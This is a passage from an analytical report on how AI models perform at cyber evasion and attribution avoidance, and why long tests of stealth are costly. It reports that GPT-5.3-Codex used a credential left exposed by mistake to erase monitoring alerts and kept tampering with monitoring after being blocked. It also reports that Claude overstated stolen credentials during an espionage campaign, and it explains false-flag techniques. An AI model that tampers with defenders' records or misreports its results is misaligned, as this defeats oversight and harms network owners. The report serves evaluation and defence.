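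Exploitation also allows a model to learn from failure. If an exploit crashes a program, the model can study the crash and try again, so having a thousand turns helps a lot. When a model sets off a monitor, it doesn't find out what triggered the alert, and by the time it learns that something went wrong, it may be too late to try again. Better reasoning helps less with evasion because each failure reveals so little. This is an inference from how exploitation and evasion work, as Irregular hasn't published the runs that would confirm it.

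### What 52 per cent would mean at the ministry

How much the average matters depends on whether an intruder can rehearse. If the ministry team can get a copy of the ministry's security product, it can run the model ten times in private and use whichever attempt worked. A model that succeeds half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, so for this purpose Sol's average matters less than whether it solved every task, which it did.

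A team that has to work live gets much less from the same model. If it faces three defences in a row and has a 52 per cent chance of getting past each, its chance of passing all three is 14 per cent. This is only a rough illustration, because the three chances wouldn't be independent and a model that failed a run in Irregular's tests may have run out of turns rather than been noticed by a monitor.

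Neither calculation covers operational security. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved every atomic task, but lists operational security among the weaknesses that would limit it in a real attack. Irregular made the same judgement about Sol. It had faulted earlier models on evasion directly, and its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex warned that the model's skills would carry over less well to operations where remaining undetected matters most.

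Irregular's testers thus judged that a model could pass every evasion task and still be weak at operational security. They don't describe what they saw, so readers can't tell whether the models reused names, left files behind or did something else. Irregular's later report on Astra doesn't list operational security as a weakness. Astra may have improved, or the report may just cover the subject in less detail.

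### OpenAI's evasion scenario

OpenAI's cyber range has a scenario called EDR Evasion, which comes closer than a puzzle task to penalising conspicuous activity. The model has to exploit a network service, move to another machine, find the network's rules for detecting intruders, and use them to avoid setting off alerts. If it sets off too many at once, the defences temporarily lock it out.

OpenAI's scenario helps the model by letting it read the detection rules. Prinos and Brush (2026), two researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai, explain in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* that leading commercial EDR products have moved away from rules that the customer sets. AI components now make some of the decisions, and how they do so varies by vendor and can't be inspected by outsiders. An intruder at the ministry might therefore find the product's rules and still not know what it would flag.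 Passing the scenario would be weak evidence that a model could evade such a product, but failing would be stronger evidence that it couldn't, because the model had help that a real intruder might lack.

GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in the scenario at first. After setting off too many alerts, it found a credential that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake and used it to erase the alerts and collect the flag. OpenAI then fixed the mistake, and the model kept trying to interfere with the monitoring but failed. It failed all 16 trials of the scenario as OpenAI had designed it, and GPT-5.4 Thinking later failed the scenario too.

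The first version is hard to score. OpenAI recorded a fail on the corrected scenario, which is fair if the test is whether the model can use its knowledge of the rules to stay quiet. The model was noisy in both versions, so full marks for the early success would credit it with a skill it hadn't shown.

However, OpenAI calls the shortcut "realistic but unintended tradecraft", and real networks do contain forgotten credentials. If the ministry's IT department had left one in a similar place, an intruder who used it to erase alerts would be more dangerous than one who accepted the lockout. Recording a simple fail omits both that ability and the fact that the model looked for another way after the defences had stopped it.

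Under MITRE's division between Stealth and Defense Impairment, the model failed at Stealth because it didn't blend in, but succeeded at Defense Impairment because it tampered with the defender's records. The division also applies to Firewall Evasion, another of OpenAI's scenarios, in which the model steals privileged credentials and changes the network's policy. GPT-5.3-Codex passed this scenario, but it found the flaw it needed by probing the service directly, which a monitor might notice. Despite the scenario's name, the pass therefore shows little about detection evasion.

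Deleting alerts also worked better in the range than it might at the ministry. As OpenAI describes the scenario, the alerts mattered only because they stopped the model from finishing, so deleting them solved the problem. The ministry's analyst might have read the first alert before it disappeared, or she might notice the gap and look for copies elsewhere.

A more informative score would record whether the model reached its objective, how many alerts it set off, whether it erased or disabled any defences, and how much an investigator could reconstruct from the traces left. GPT-5.3-Codex's early run would score well on the objective and on defences, but badly on alerts. OpenAI reports nothing on reconstruction, because the scenario ends when the model gets the flag and includes no investigator.

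## Attribution avoidance: not being named

An investigator can reconstruct everything an intruder did and still not know who the intruder was. The analyst at the trade ministry might find the backdoor, list the stolen documents and trace the traffic to a rented server, yet be unable to tell her minister which government wanted the documents. AI could make her job harder by helping the team disguise itself, or by giving so many other people the same skills that the team no longer stands out. But if the team uses an AI company's model, the company may have a record of much of the operation.

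### How investigators identify an intruder

Security analysts often group similar intrusions under an invented name, such as Sandworm or GTG-20006, whether or not they know who is responsible. In *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks*, Lee uses "true attribution" only for identifying the person, organisation or state behind an intrusion.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into technical, operational and strategic levels. On the technical level, investigators ask how the intruders got in and what tools and servers they used. On the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was and what sort of group could have prepared it. On the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. At the ministry, the technical evidence would include the email, the backdoor and the server. The operational evidence would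 be that the intruders stayed for eight months and took only negotiating papers. The strategic question would be which government gains from reading those papers.

Attribution usually becomes less certain as investigators move from technical to strategic questions, because a log file can show how a program got onto a computer but rarely why somebody put it there. Rid and Buchanan therefore argue that attribution comes in degrees of confidence rather than being either solved or unsolved. What investigators can establish depends partly on how much time, money and political effort a government commits, and the government decides when the answer is good enough to act on.

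Some clues to an attacker's identity are weak on their own. American prosecutors who charged five Chinese army officers in 2014 noted that the officers' control channel was inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, matching Shanghai office hours. Spy software called Careto, exposed the same year, contained Spanish slang that its discoverers thought a non-native speaker was unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan say both kinds of clue are easy to fake, though investigators still use them to support conclusions reached in other ways.

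Personal mistakes can be more useful to investigators. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, found that someone using the handle "cpyy" had taken part in a series of breaches. Registration data connected the handle to a man named Chen Ping. Pictures in the "office" folder of Chen's online photo album showed military hats and other details that led Hartley to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several sources agree, but they report that security companies disagree about how much weight to give research on online personas.

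Governments can also use evidence from outside the victim's network. After a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and several universities came to light in 1998, American investigators drew on intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An informant could still expose the team even if an AI model removed every trace from the ministry's computers.

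### Anonymity, deniability and false flags

A team can avoid attribution through anonymity, deniability or a false flag. Anonymity means that the ministry has no good suspect. With deniability, the ministry has a suspect but can't prove that a government was responsible, perhaps because the hackers work for a private contractor. *Honing Cyber Attribution* examines how states hide their role by delegating the work to outsiders. In a false flag operation, the team plants evidence so that the ministry blames somebody else.

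Anonymity requires leaving few clues, while deniability depends mostly on how the sponsor recruits, pays and instructs people. A false flag is harder in one respect, because the team has to plant false clues that are consistent with each other and with any other evidence investigators can find.

Some analysts noticed that Olympic Destroyer, malware that wiped computers during the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, resembled the work of Lazarus, the group linked to North Korea. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, examined an affected server in a hotel near the Games and found that the malware's code for deleting files was very similar to code Lazarus had used. The link was weak because the two routines differed slightly. Cisco Talos points out that unrelated groups may take code from the same source, and that some copy another group's features to mislead analysts.

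The stronger clue was the "Rich header", a little-known record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a file, listing the tools that built it. The header in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in Lazarus malware. SecurityWeek reports that Kaspersky found no other files in its database with this header.

Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the file. The header indicated that the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's development software. But the file referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that version was current, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. When the analysts built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. They concluded that someone had copied the Lazarus header into the file.

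Kaspersky also found a copy of the malware uploaded from France to a scanning service on the day of the attack. If its timestamp is accurate, the attackers built this version less than two hours after they hit the hotels. It had a genuine header, and the attackers had removed an hour-long delay before the computers shut down. Kaspersky suspects that they were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header. They were also careless about passwords. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) notes that the North Korean attacks protected the malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123".

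The false flag pointing to Lazarus did not convince Kaspersky, but it took up investigators' time, and ruling out Lazarus did not identify the real attackers. *The Olympic False Flag* left that question open, although Kaspersky had found some methods and service providers that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before. Kaspersky is a Russian company, so it had no obvious patriotic reason to publish that finding.

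Cases like this one can't show how often false flags work, because a successful false flag would look like a correct attribution. This case does show how difficult they are. The attackers chose a clue that few people would have thought to forge, but their forgery was exposed because it didn't match the rest of the file. An AI agent might be good at checking a forgery for such mismatches before release, but investigators could also use one to look for them.

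### What a victim can do with a name

The ministry can replace its laptops and close its security holes without knowing who the intruders are, but it has to identify them to act against them. TaoSecurity's *Five Reasons Attribution Matters* (2014) lists law enforcement, diplomacy and sanctions among the measures that require attribution, and Rid and Buchanan add military action. If the intruders escape these measures by staying unidentified, they risk less and may be more willing to try again.

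A false flag can also harm the country it implicates. Axios warned that if the United States had wrongly blamed North Korea for Olympic Destroyer, it could have led to sanctions or even war. Anonymity creates less of this danger, although a victim may still guess who attacked it.

Many states, however, keep hacking after being named. In February 2013, Mandiant published a report on APT1, a hacking group it linked to the Chinese army. According to Rid and Buchanan, the group's activity stopped for 41 days and remained below its usual level until nearly 160 days after the report. The operators of another campaign from China moved their control servers to Hong Kong. If Anthropic is right to connect GTG-20006 with Midnight Blizzard, that group has also kept spying despite years of publicity.

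Even the pauses may have little to do with being named. The operators of two other campaigns, MiniDuke and Icefog, retreated after Kaspersky published its findings, although it had not identified a suspect or even a country. Perhaps they left because defenders now knew what to look for. This makes it hard to tell how much of APT1's 41-day pause came from embarrassment and how much from having to rebuild.

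Governments also choose whether to name anyone. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, described a destructive attack on the Saudi state oil company and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without explicitly connecting the two. Nineteen months later, the Justice Department charged the five Chinese officers by name. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, separates the decision to go public from identifying the attacker, and argues that states have already attributed much of the significant activity. The trade minister might know who took the papers and say nothing because she still wants a deal.

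Attribution avoidance therefore adds most to the harm when the victim would have acted on knowing who the attacker was. Criminals within reach of the police have good reason to fear being identified. Rid and Buchanan describe how the operator of the drug market Silk Road and a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous were arrested after giving themselves away through small mistakes. A government that expects only a protest in response may not find a convincing disguise worth much effort. Rid and Buchanan feared that "attribution fatigue" would set in if being caught had no consequences.

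Anonymity also suits some purposes better than others. A government that wants to force a concession has to make its demand known, which usually reveals its identity. The ministry team makes no demands, so it can benefit without anyone outside the delegation learning of the theft.

### Whether skill still points to a state

Investigators have long treated great skill as a sign of state involvement. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, used four or five zero-day exploits and must have required testing on similar machines. Rid and Buchanan concluded that few governments, and no non-state groups, could have built and tested it.

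In its September 2026 report, Anthropic claims that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. Its evidence is that a hacktivist, several criminals and an espionage group all used AI agents to run multi-victim campaigns that would previously have needed whole teams. It concludes that such attackers now differ mainly in their intent.

An automated process run by GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group whose agents kept records between sessions, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances in one month. An investigator who saw only the exploits might have suspected an experienced government team, but Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates. It does not name a sponsor or say whether the two worked for the state.

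But the claim is too broad for the most demanding operations. Anthropic acknowledges that none of its cases depended on a technique defenders had never seen, and none resembles Stuxnet. A model can help write code for attacking a centrifuge, but somebody still has to obtain a centrifuge to test it on. Anthropic also sees only people who use Claude, so its cases leave out any skilled group that doesn't.

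A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the spread of skill could matter. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is one chance in five that a state was responsible for an intrusion, or odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that the intruders were highly skilled. To update her odds, she multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of state intruders who show such skill divided by the share of other intruders who do.

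| Invented figures | Before AI spreads the skill | After AI spreads the skill |
|---|---|---|
| State intruders who show high skill | 60% | 60% |
| Other intruders who show high skill | 6% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 1.5 |
| New odds that a state was responsible | 10 to 4 | 1.5 to 4 |
| New probability | 71% | 27% |

In the first case, the evidence of skill makes a state the likely culprit. In the second, it barely changes the investigator's original estimate of 20 per cent. The state's team is harder to identify only because so many other people can now do what it does.

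Any model that makes ordinary criminals much better at breaking into systems could also make state attackers harder to identify. A test of whether a model can hide an attacker's identity would miss this effect, because nobody has to ask the model to hide anything.

The example probably exaggerates the damage to attribution, since investigators rarely rely on skill alone. To get back to 71 per cent, the investigator would need another piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6.7, and one reused server might be enough. But that evidence has to be independent of the skill. Patience and careful planning may come from the same AI-assisted process as the skill, so she can't multiply in a separate ratio for each.

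The same reasoning applies to planted clues. The Rich header seemed to be strong evidence that Lazarus was responsible as long as investigators thought that almost nobody would forge one. If AI makes forgery easy, the likelihood ratio of such fingerprints will fall too.

Intent may be more reliable evidence because it is harder to disguise. GTG-20006 targeted Ukrainian officials and companies in the military drone supply chain, which helps narrow down who its customers might be. The ministry team can use another group's tools and work another country's office hours, but it still has to steal the negotiating papers its sponsor wants. It could also steal papers it doesn't need as a distraction, but that would take extra work and increase the chance of discovery. Intent still can't identify the sponsor if several governments are interested in the same negotiation.

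### AI-assisted disguise in text and code

The best examples of people using AI to disguise authorship come from propaganda operations. Anthropic found operators asking Claude to remove signs of machine-written text and make posts sound natural. A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic ran a pro-Russian news operation meant to look local, and exported posts from friendly Telegram channels to have their style analysed and cloned. Bandcampro, the criminal who posed as an American veteran, also used AI to avoid Russian phrasing.

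Someone who imitates a writer's style well may still leave other clues. Anthropic describes a network of about 70 fake news websites that published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. The sites looked independent, but they shared hosting, and Anthropic traced them to a French advertising agency. It could not establish which customers had paid for the articles, so the agency still gave them deniability.

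These cases show that people want this kind of help, but they don't show how well it works. Anthropic doesn't report how often a specialist would have identified the real author from the text alone. The cases also involve public writing, and the ministry team needs very little of it.

When a model writes code, it might hide an author's habits without being asked. Two groups that use the same model to write malware could produce similar programs, much as groups that share a library do. Investigators would then have to be more careful about treating similar code as a sign of a common author. This is only an inference, and it doesn't mean that models are good at imitating a particular group. The Claude agents that Balassone and colleagues assigned to imitate known state groups mostly failed to behave like them.

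Existing test scores are of little help in measuring attribution avoidance, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Irregular don't report a separate score for it. Attack Surface AI's *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls for new tests of stealth and operational security, partly because improvement in these skills would make AI-assisted attacks harder to recognise.

### GTG-1002 and the AI company's logs

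The ministry's analyst sees only what happens on the ministry's network, but a company whose model an intruder uses may also see the intruder's instructions, working hours and other victims in its logs. Attack Surface AI describes such logs as the clearest and most detailed source of information about AI use in cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025) describes a group the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September and spent ten days mapping its activity and banning its accounts. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

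The operators had built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

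Claude also wrote detailed notes on the stolen credentials, the systems it had explored and the progress of each attack, which helped the group resume work and hand it over to other operators. The notes also show how much a provider might learn from a single customer's logs. Without those logs, investigators would have had to collect evidence from each victim separately and work out that the intrusions were connected.

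None of this automatically identifies the sponsor. Anthropic's blog post on the case states with "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group, while the full report calls it one without qualification. Neither document gives the reasons. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of them in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. The logs showed that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't disclose all the evidence.

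The working hours are consistent with the conclusion but weak evidence for it, since an impostor could fake them and a private Chinese company might keep the same hours. The overlaps with earlier groups could be much stronger evidence if they were servers that only one group had used, since those would point to that group. Addresses in a shared relay network would be much weaker evidence of who the operators were.

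Outsiders couldn't tell, because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that it gave no "attribution hint" either. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that indicators let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. Indicators would also have let independent analysts compare GTG-1002's servers with those of known groups, but probably wouldn't have proved who gave the orders.

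Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others. Some specialists could therefore check part of the evidence, but the public had to trust a company reporting on the misuse of its own product. The blog post originally gave the AI's request rate as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Readers could check the rate against the full report, which gives the lower figure, but they had no similar way to check the attribution.

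The accusation had political effects anyway. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports that China rejected it. Less than two weeks after the report on the campaign, three Republican committee chairmen asked Anthropic to testify, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), whose headline called the campaign a "PRC Cyber Operation". Graham (2025), who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, described the campaign on his witness form as sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. MITRE ATT&CK more cautiously refers to an espionage group with a "likely China nexus". Readers without access to the private evidence can't judge which wording is justified.

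Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a Chinese state group to build something in-house rather than use an American company's model. She suggested that the attackers wanted Anthropic to expose them, as a message to Washington. That is possible, but they went to some trouble to mislead Claude about what they were doing. They may have wanted a capable model and thought the risk of being named later was acceptable.

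### Stolen accounts and local models

Stolen keys like bandcampro's make a provider's records less useful. Anthropic lists "cover" among their benefits to attackers, because the activity initially appears to come from the legitimate customer. GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, used only stolen keys for a month and rotated between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. Anthropic still worked out that one French speaker was behind the campaign and reconstructed what this person had done to the victims.

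Intruders would have more protection if they ran an open-weight model on their own machines, since provider logs miss such users completely, as Attack Surface AI warns. If intruders split an attack between several companies' models, each company also sees only part of it.

If GTG-1002 had used a local model, Anthropic would have had nothing to report. The victims could still have found traces on their networks, and governments could still have used informants and intercepted messages. The agent's notes would have been on the group's own computers, and investigators could have read them only by getting into those computers or finding the notes exposed, as TrendAI did with bandcampro's logs.

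Attack Surface AI predicts that intruders will move away from hosted models if open-weight ones become about as cost-effective, if safeguards make hosted models too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. Stronger safeguards therefore deny help to people who depend on a hosted model, but may also lead more capable groups to work where no provider can see them. AI companies might then report fewer serious cases even if AI-assisted espionage were increasing.

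Attack Surface AI suggests replacing some of the lost evidence with, among other measures, decoy systems designed to attract AI agents and record what they do. These would work whether or not the agent ran on a company's servers. They would probably reveal more about the agent's methods than about its sponsor, and a team that wanted only one ministry's papers might never touch a decoy.

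## Why tradecraft is expensive to test

A realistic test of the ministry theft would last eight months. It would need officials who forget their passwords, analysts who investigate odd logins, and a hosting company that sometimes turns customers away. Afterward, investigators who hadn't been told who sponsored the theft would try to identify the sponsor. Published tests of AI models are far less realistic than this, mostly for practical reasons.

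### Elapsed time

A one-day test can barely distinguish a careful intruder from a careless one, as the survival formula for persistence showed. The same formula gives the price of a test that can. Suppose testers want to show that a model's daily risk of discovery is below 0.1 per cent, and defenders never discover it during the test. Testers can rule out a daily risk of h with 95 per cent confidence once the chance of surviving n days, (1 − h)^n, falls to 5 per cent, which happens when

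n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h) ≈ 3 / h.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a daily risk of 0.1 per cent, it requires about 3,000 exposure-days. An exposure-day is one day that one copy of the model spends inside one monitored network. A single range would take more than eight years to supply them, and a hundred would take 30 days.

If defenders catch the model even once, testers need many more exposure-days to support the same claim.

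| Claim about the daily risk | No discoveries | One discovery | Two discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 days | 470 days | 630 days |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 days | 4,700 days | 6,300 days |

A model that only just meets the standard would usually fail the test. If its true daily risk of discovery is 0.05 per cent, half the limit, it has a 22 per cent chance of going 3,000 days without being discovered. Even at 0.01 per cent, defenders would discover it in about a quarter of such tests.

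Using a hundred ranges saves years, but it assumes that the risk of discovery is the same every day. No copy of the model runs past day 30, so the test can't show whether an intrusion would survive the IT department replacing the laptops in month four. Thirteen runs of eight months would use about the same number of exposure-days. If defenders discovered none of them, testers could say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 79 per cent of such intrusions would last the whole negotiation. That is closer to what the ministry wants to know, but it would take eight months to find out.

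The result of an eight-month test might be out of date by the time the test ends. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, the newest models at the end of the test would be able to handle tasks about three times as long as the newest models could at the start.

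Testers need much less evidence to show that a model hides badly than to show that it hides well. If defenders have a 20 per cent chance of catching a model each day, they will catch about eight copies out of ten within a week. A developer can therefore clear a clumsy model quickly, but models that hide well enough to be a concern need more testing. A model may also perform clumsily only because nobody told it to avoid detection.

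### Skipping the quiet days

Testers could save time by moving the range's clock forward whenever nothing is happening. At one hour per simulated day, eight months of restarts, expired passwords and replaced laptops would fit into ten days. This would be a reasonable test of whether a backdoor survives routine changes.

Speeding up the test 24 times would make it a worse test of whether the intruder evades a human analyst. In a real intrusion, she might notice an odd login in March, read about a similar one in a security company's report in May, and go back to the March logs. Testers can deliver the report on cue, but then their script largely determines what she learns and when. She also can't think 24 times faster to keep up. An AI defender might keep up, but it would still learn only from what the testers gave it.

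The faster clock also disadvantages the intruder. A model that needs 15 hours to get around a new obstacle would lose more than two simulated weeks, and the ministry might finish its investigation in that time.

A test that skips quiet days also misses any mistakes the agent would make on them. Volt Typhoon stayed hidden partly by doing very little, but an idle AI agent might check its backdoor every few minutes and be detected. Testers could run a random sample of days at full length to look for such mistakes, but they would again need many days to catch a rare one.

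### Defenders who react

AISI's early ranges tested long attacks without opposition. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The models did better the more computing they used, with no sign of levelling off, so a test that uses little computing understates what an attacker with more of it could get from the same model.

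AISI reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the company range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. But AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts. A model could therefore complete all 32 steps without trying to avoid detection.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has some defences. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range so far, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Each model's goal was to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

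Software on the range's machines could automatically block suspicious activity. But according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range had no security operations centre (the team that monitors an organisation's network), and no human or AI responded to incidents. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, rightly said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

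Adding such a team to the same runs wouldn't have settled the question. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so its 12 runs amount to roughly eight days of exposure. Even if analysts had monitored every run and noticed nothing, the daily risk of discovery could still have been as high as about 30 per cent by the rule of three. An intruder facing that risk would be very unlikely to last a month at the ministry.

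The median run cost $168, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, 3,000 exposure-days of continuous work would cost nearly $800,000 in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. A patient intruder would need far fewer tokens. Defenders would be harder to supply. Staffing each of a hundred ranges with one analyst during office hours would take a hundred analysts for a month, and round-the-clock cover would take more than four times as many.

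AI defenders are the obvious alternative. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker took over every machine in a set of professional and military-grade exercises. Adding an AI defender to the same networks cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent. A score from an undefended range can therefore badly overstate how well a model would do against a defender.

But an attacker's score then depends on which defender it faces. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* notes that both sides benefit from the same improvements in AI. If testers upgrade the defender each year, the attacker's score could stay flat while its skill improved a lot. If they keep the old defender, the test gradually stops resembling a real network. Testers would probably have to run both versions, which doubles the work.

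An AI defender makes detection easy to time. In the June 2026 study of agents imitating known hacking groups, Balassone and colleagues measured the time from each attacker's first visible action to the defender's first detection, and recorded what gave the attacker away. The time is more useful than a pass or fail because it can distinguish a model the defender caught in the first minute from one it caught in the fifth hour.

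Testers also need to repeat each test enough times to tell whether a quiet run was luck. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, found that current AI systems could alter their attack code to get past a machine's defences but left warning signals when under pressure. The systems' results also varied greatly from one run to the next.

### A network that people use

A network's employees are harder to simulate than its machines. At the ministry, officials log in from hotels, forget to close connections and send one another very large attachments. An intruder can hide among these events, and the false alarms they cause take up analysts' time. On a range with no users, almost any activity could be the attacker's, so the same behaviour might look more suspicious than it would at the ministry. A defender who sees few false alarms also has time to investigate every real one.

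AISI's experience suggests that even a simplified network takes a lot of work to build. It spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try. Zero Energy had no real users, cloud identity services or accumulated old equipment, and AISI had to switch off one of Windows's protections because it didn't work well with the simulation software.

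More complicated ranges also leave more room for mistakes. AISI meant the models to break into Zero Energy's internal systems from further outside, but a router error let them reach those systems directly. They still had no login credentials. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether models can break in from the internet, and AISI will have to rebuild part of the test.

A buyer can avoid some of the building work. SpecterOps, an American security company that helped AISI build its ranges, advertises dozens of ready-made networks in *Cyber Ranges for AI* and offers to run many copies at once. This could help with a test that needs a hundred ranges, but a hundred copies of one network don't provide the same evidence as a hundred different networks. The copies share the same weaknesses, so a model that finds a blind spot in one may have found it in all of them.

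*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, the company behind the evasion scores, describes private scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model has to sequence many steps and recover from errors. Some scenarios also simulate employees, who vary in how carefully they treat a suspicious message. Monitoring tools respond to what the attacker does. In some scenarios, the model must find passwords in recorded meetings. The most ambitious level simulates a full campaign with several possible routes.

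CyScenarioBench is a clear improvement on a puzzle because the model has to remember which password works where, keep a false identity consistent and decide when moving to another machine is too risky. But Irregular doesn't say how much a model's score drops for alerting the monitors, and it admits that simulated environments can't fully reproduce defenders and human behaviour. An eight-month test would mostly be meant to find errors that build up over a long run, and Irregular admits that its instruments for measuring that build-up are still coarse.

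Testers can also use a system they already own. AISI had models attack the platform where its engineers test new software, and reports that one model chained five steps to reach other users' work. That attack cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. Because the platform was real, nobody had to build flaws into it. The experiment found a way in at low cost, but it wasn't designed to show whether a model could keep its access for months.

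### Graders, investigators and human baselines

An expert has to judge operational security, whereas a computer can check a flag instantly. After the ministry run, someone would need to read months of logs and decide whether the intruder had reused a name, left files behind or created a link to another operation. Experts might disagree about whether a trace was serious, so testers would need at least two graders for a sample of the runs and a way to settle disagreements.

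A test of attribution avoidance needs investigators who don't know who the intruder is. It also needs suspects, so testers would have to invent several groups, each with earlier intrusions that the investigators could compare with the new one. If the investigators knew that an AI developer had staged every case, they would also have to ignore the developer as the most likely sponsor.

Testers would need many cases to detect even a large effect. Suppose investigators normally name the right sponsor 70 per cent of the time, and AI help for the intruder would reduce this to 40 per cent. Testers would need about 42 cases with AI help and 42 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance. Each case needs a new intrusion, since an investigator who has seen the answer to one case can't attempt it again.

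Such a test would probably still make hiding look too easy, because it would lack informants, intercepted messages and an AI company's logs unless testers made them up.

Human baselines add another cost. Measuring uplift directly over a six-month operation, with ten people using the model and ten working without it, would take ten person-years of skilled labour, plus the cost of paying defenders. In Zero Energy, AISI did not measure how much its models would help a human attacker. A model's solo score can't replace that measurement, because someone who knows when to overrule the model may do much better with it than either would alone.

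### What human red teams manage

Governments and banks already pay for long tests by red teams, specialists who attack an organisation with its permission. The clearest figures come from the US Defense Department's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* describes Persistent Cyber Operations, in which red teams stay in military networks for much longer than the usual one or two weeks. DOT&E argues that the extra time lets red teams scout more stealthily and find subtler weaknesses.

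One such operation in the 2023 financial year lasted about six months and involved three red teams working in several regions, with targets based on real intelligence. DOT&E also pays for separate teams to plan the assessments, analyse the results and report on them, so that the red teams don't evaluate their own work.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some large financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, which imitate real attackers on live systems. The technical standards require at least 12 weeks of active attack. An external red team must have a manager with at least five years' experience, plus at least two other testers. In the United States, CISA's SILENTSHIELD assessments imitate a state hacking group over a long period without warning the defenders. In 2023 one team operated inside a federal agency for about five months before it began working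 openly with the agency's staff.

None of these would provide 3,000 exposure-days. The Defense Department's three teams accumulated about 540 in total, if each team counts as a separate intrusion. To reach 3,000, testers would need about 20 assessments as long as the SILENTSHIELD one, or 36 of the shortest that DORA allows, and they would have to go undiscovered in all of them.

Human red teams look for weaknesses, describe how they got past the defenders and let the organisation fix what they found. They don't try to estimate the daily risk of discovery so precisely. DOT&E concluded from its 2023 assessments that perimeter defences were mostly effective but that red teams generally succeeded once inside. It didn't calculate how often an intruder would last eight months. AI developers could also reasonably accept one or two long, closely observed runs as evidence, but they should draw only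 modest conclusions, because a single five-month run without discovery is compatible with a daily risk of nearly 2 per cent. At that risk, fewer than 1 intrusion in 100 would last eight months.

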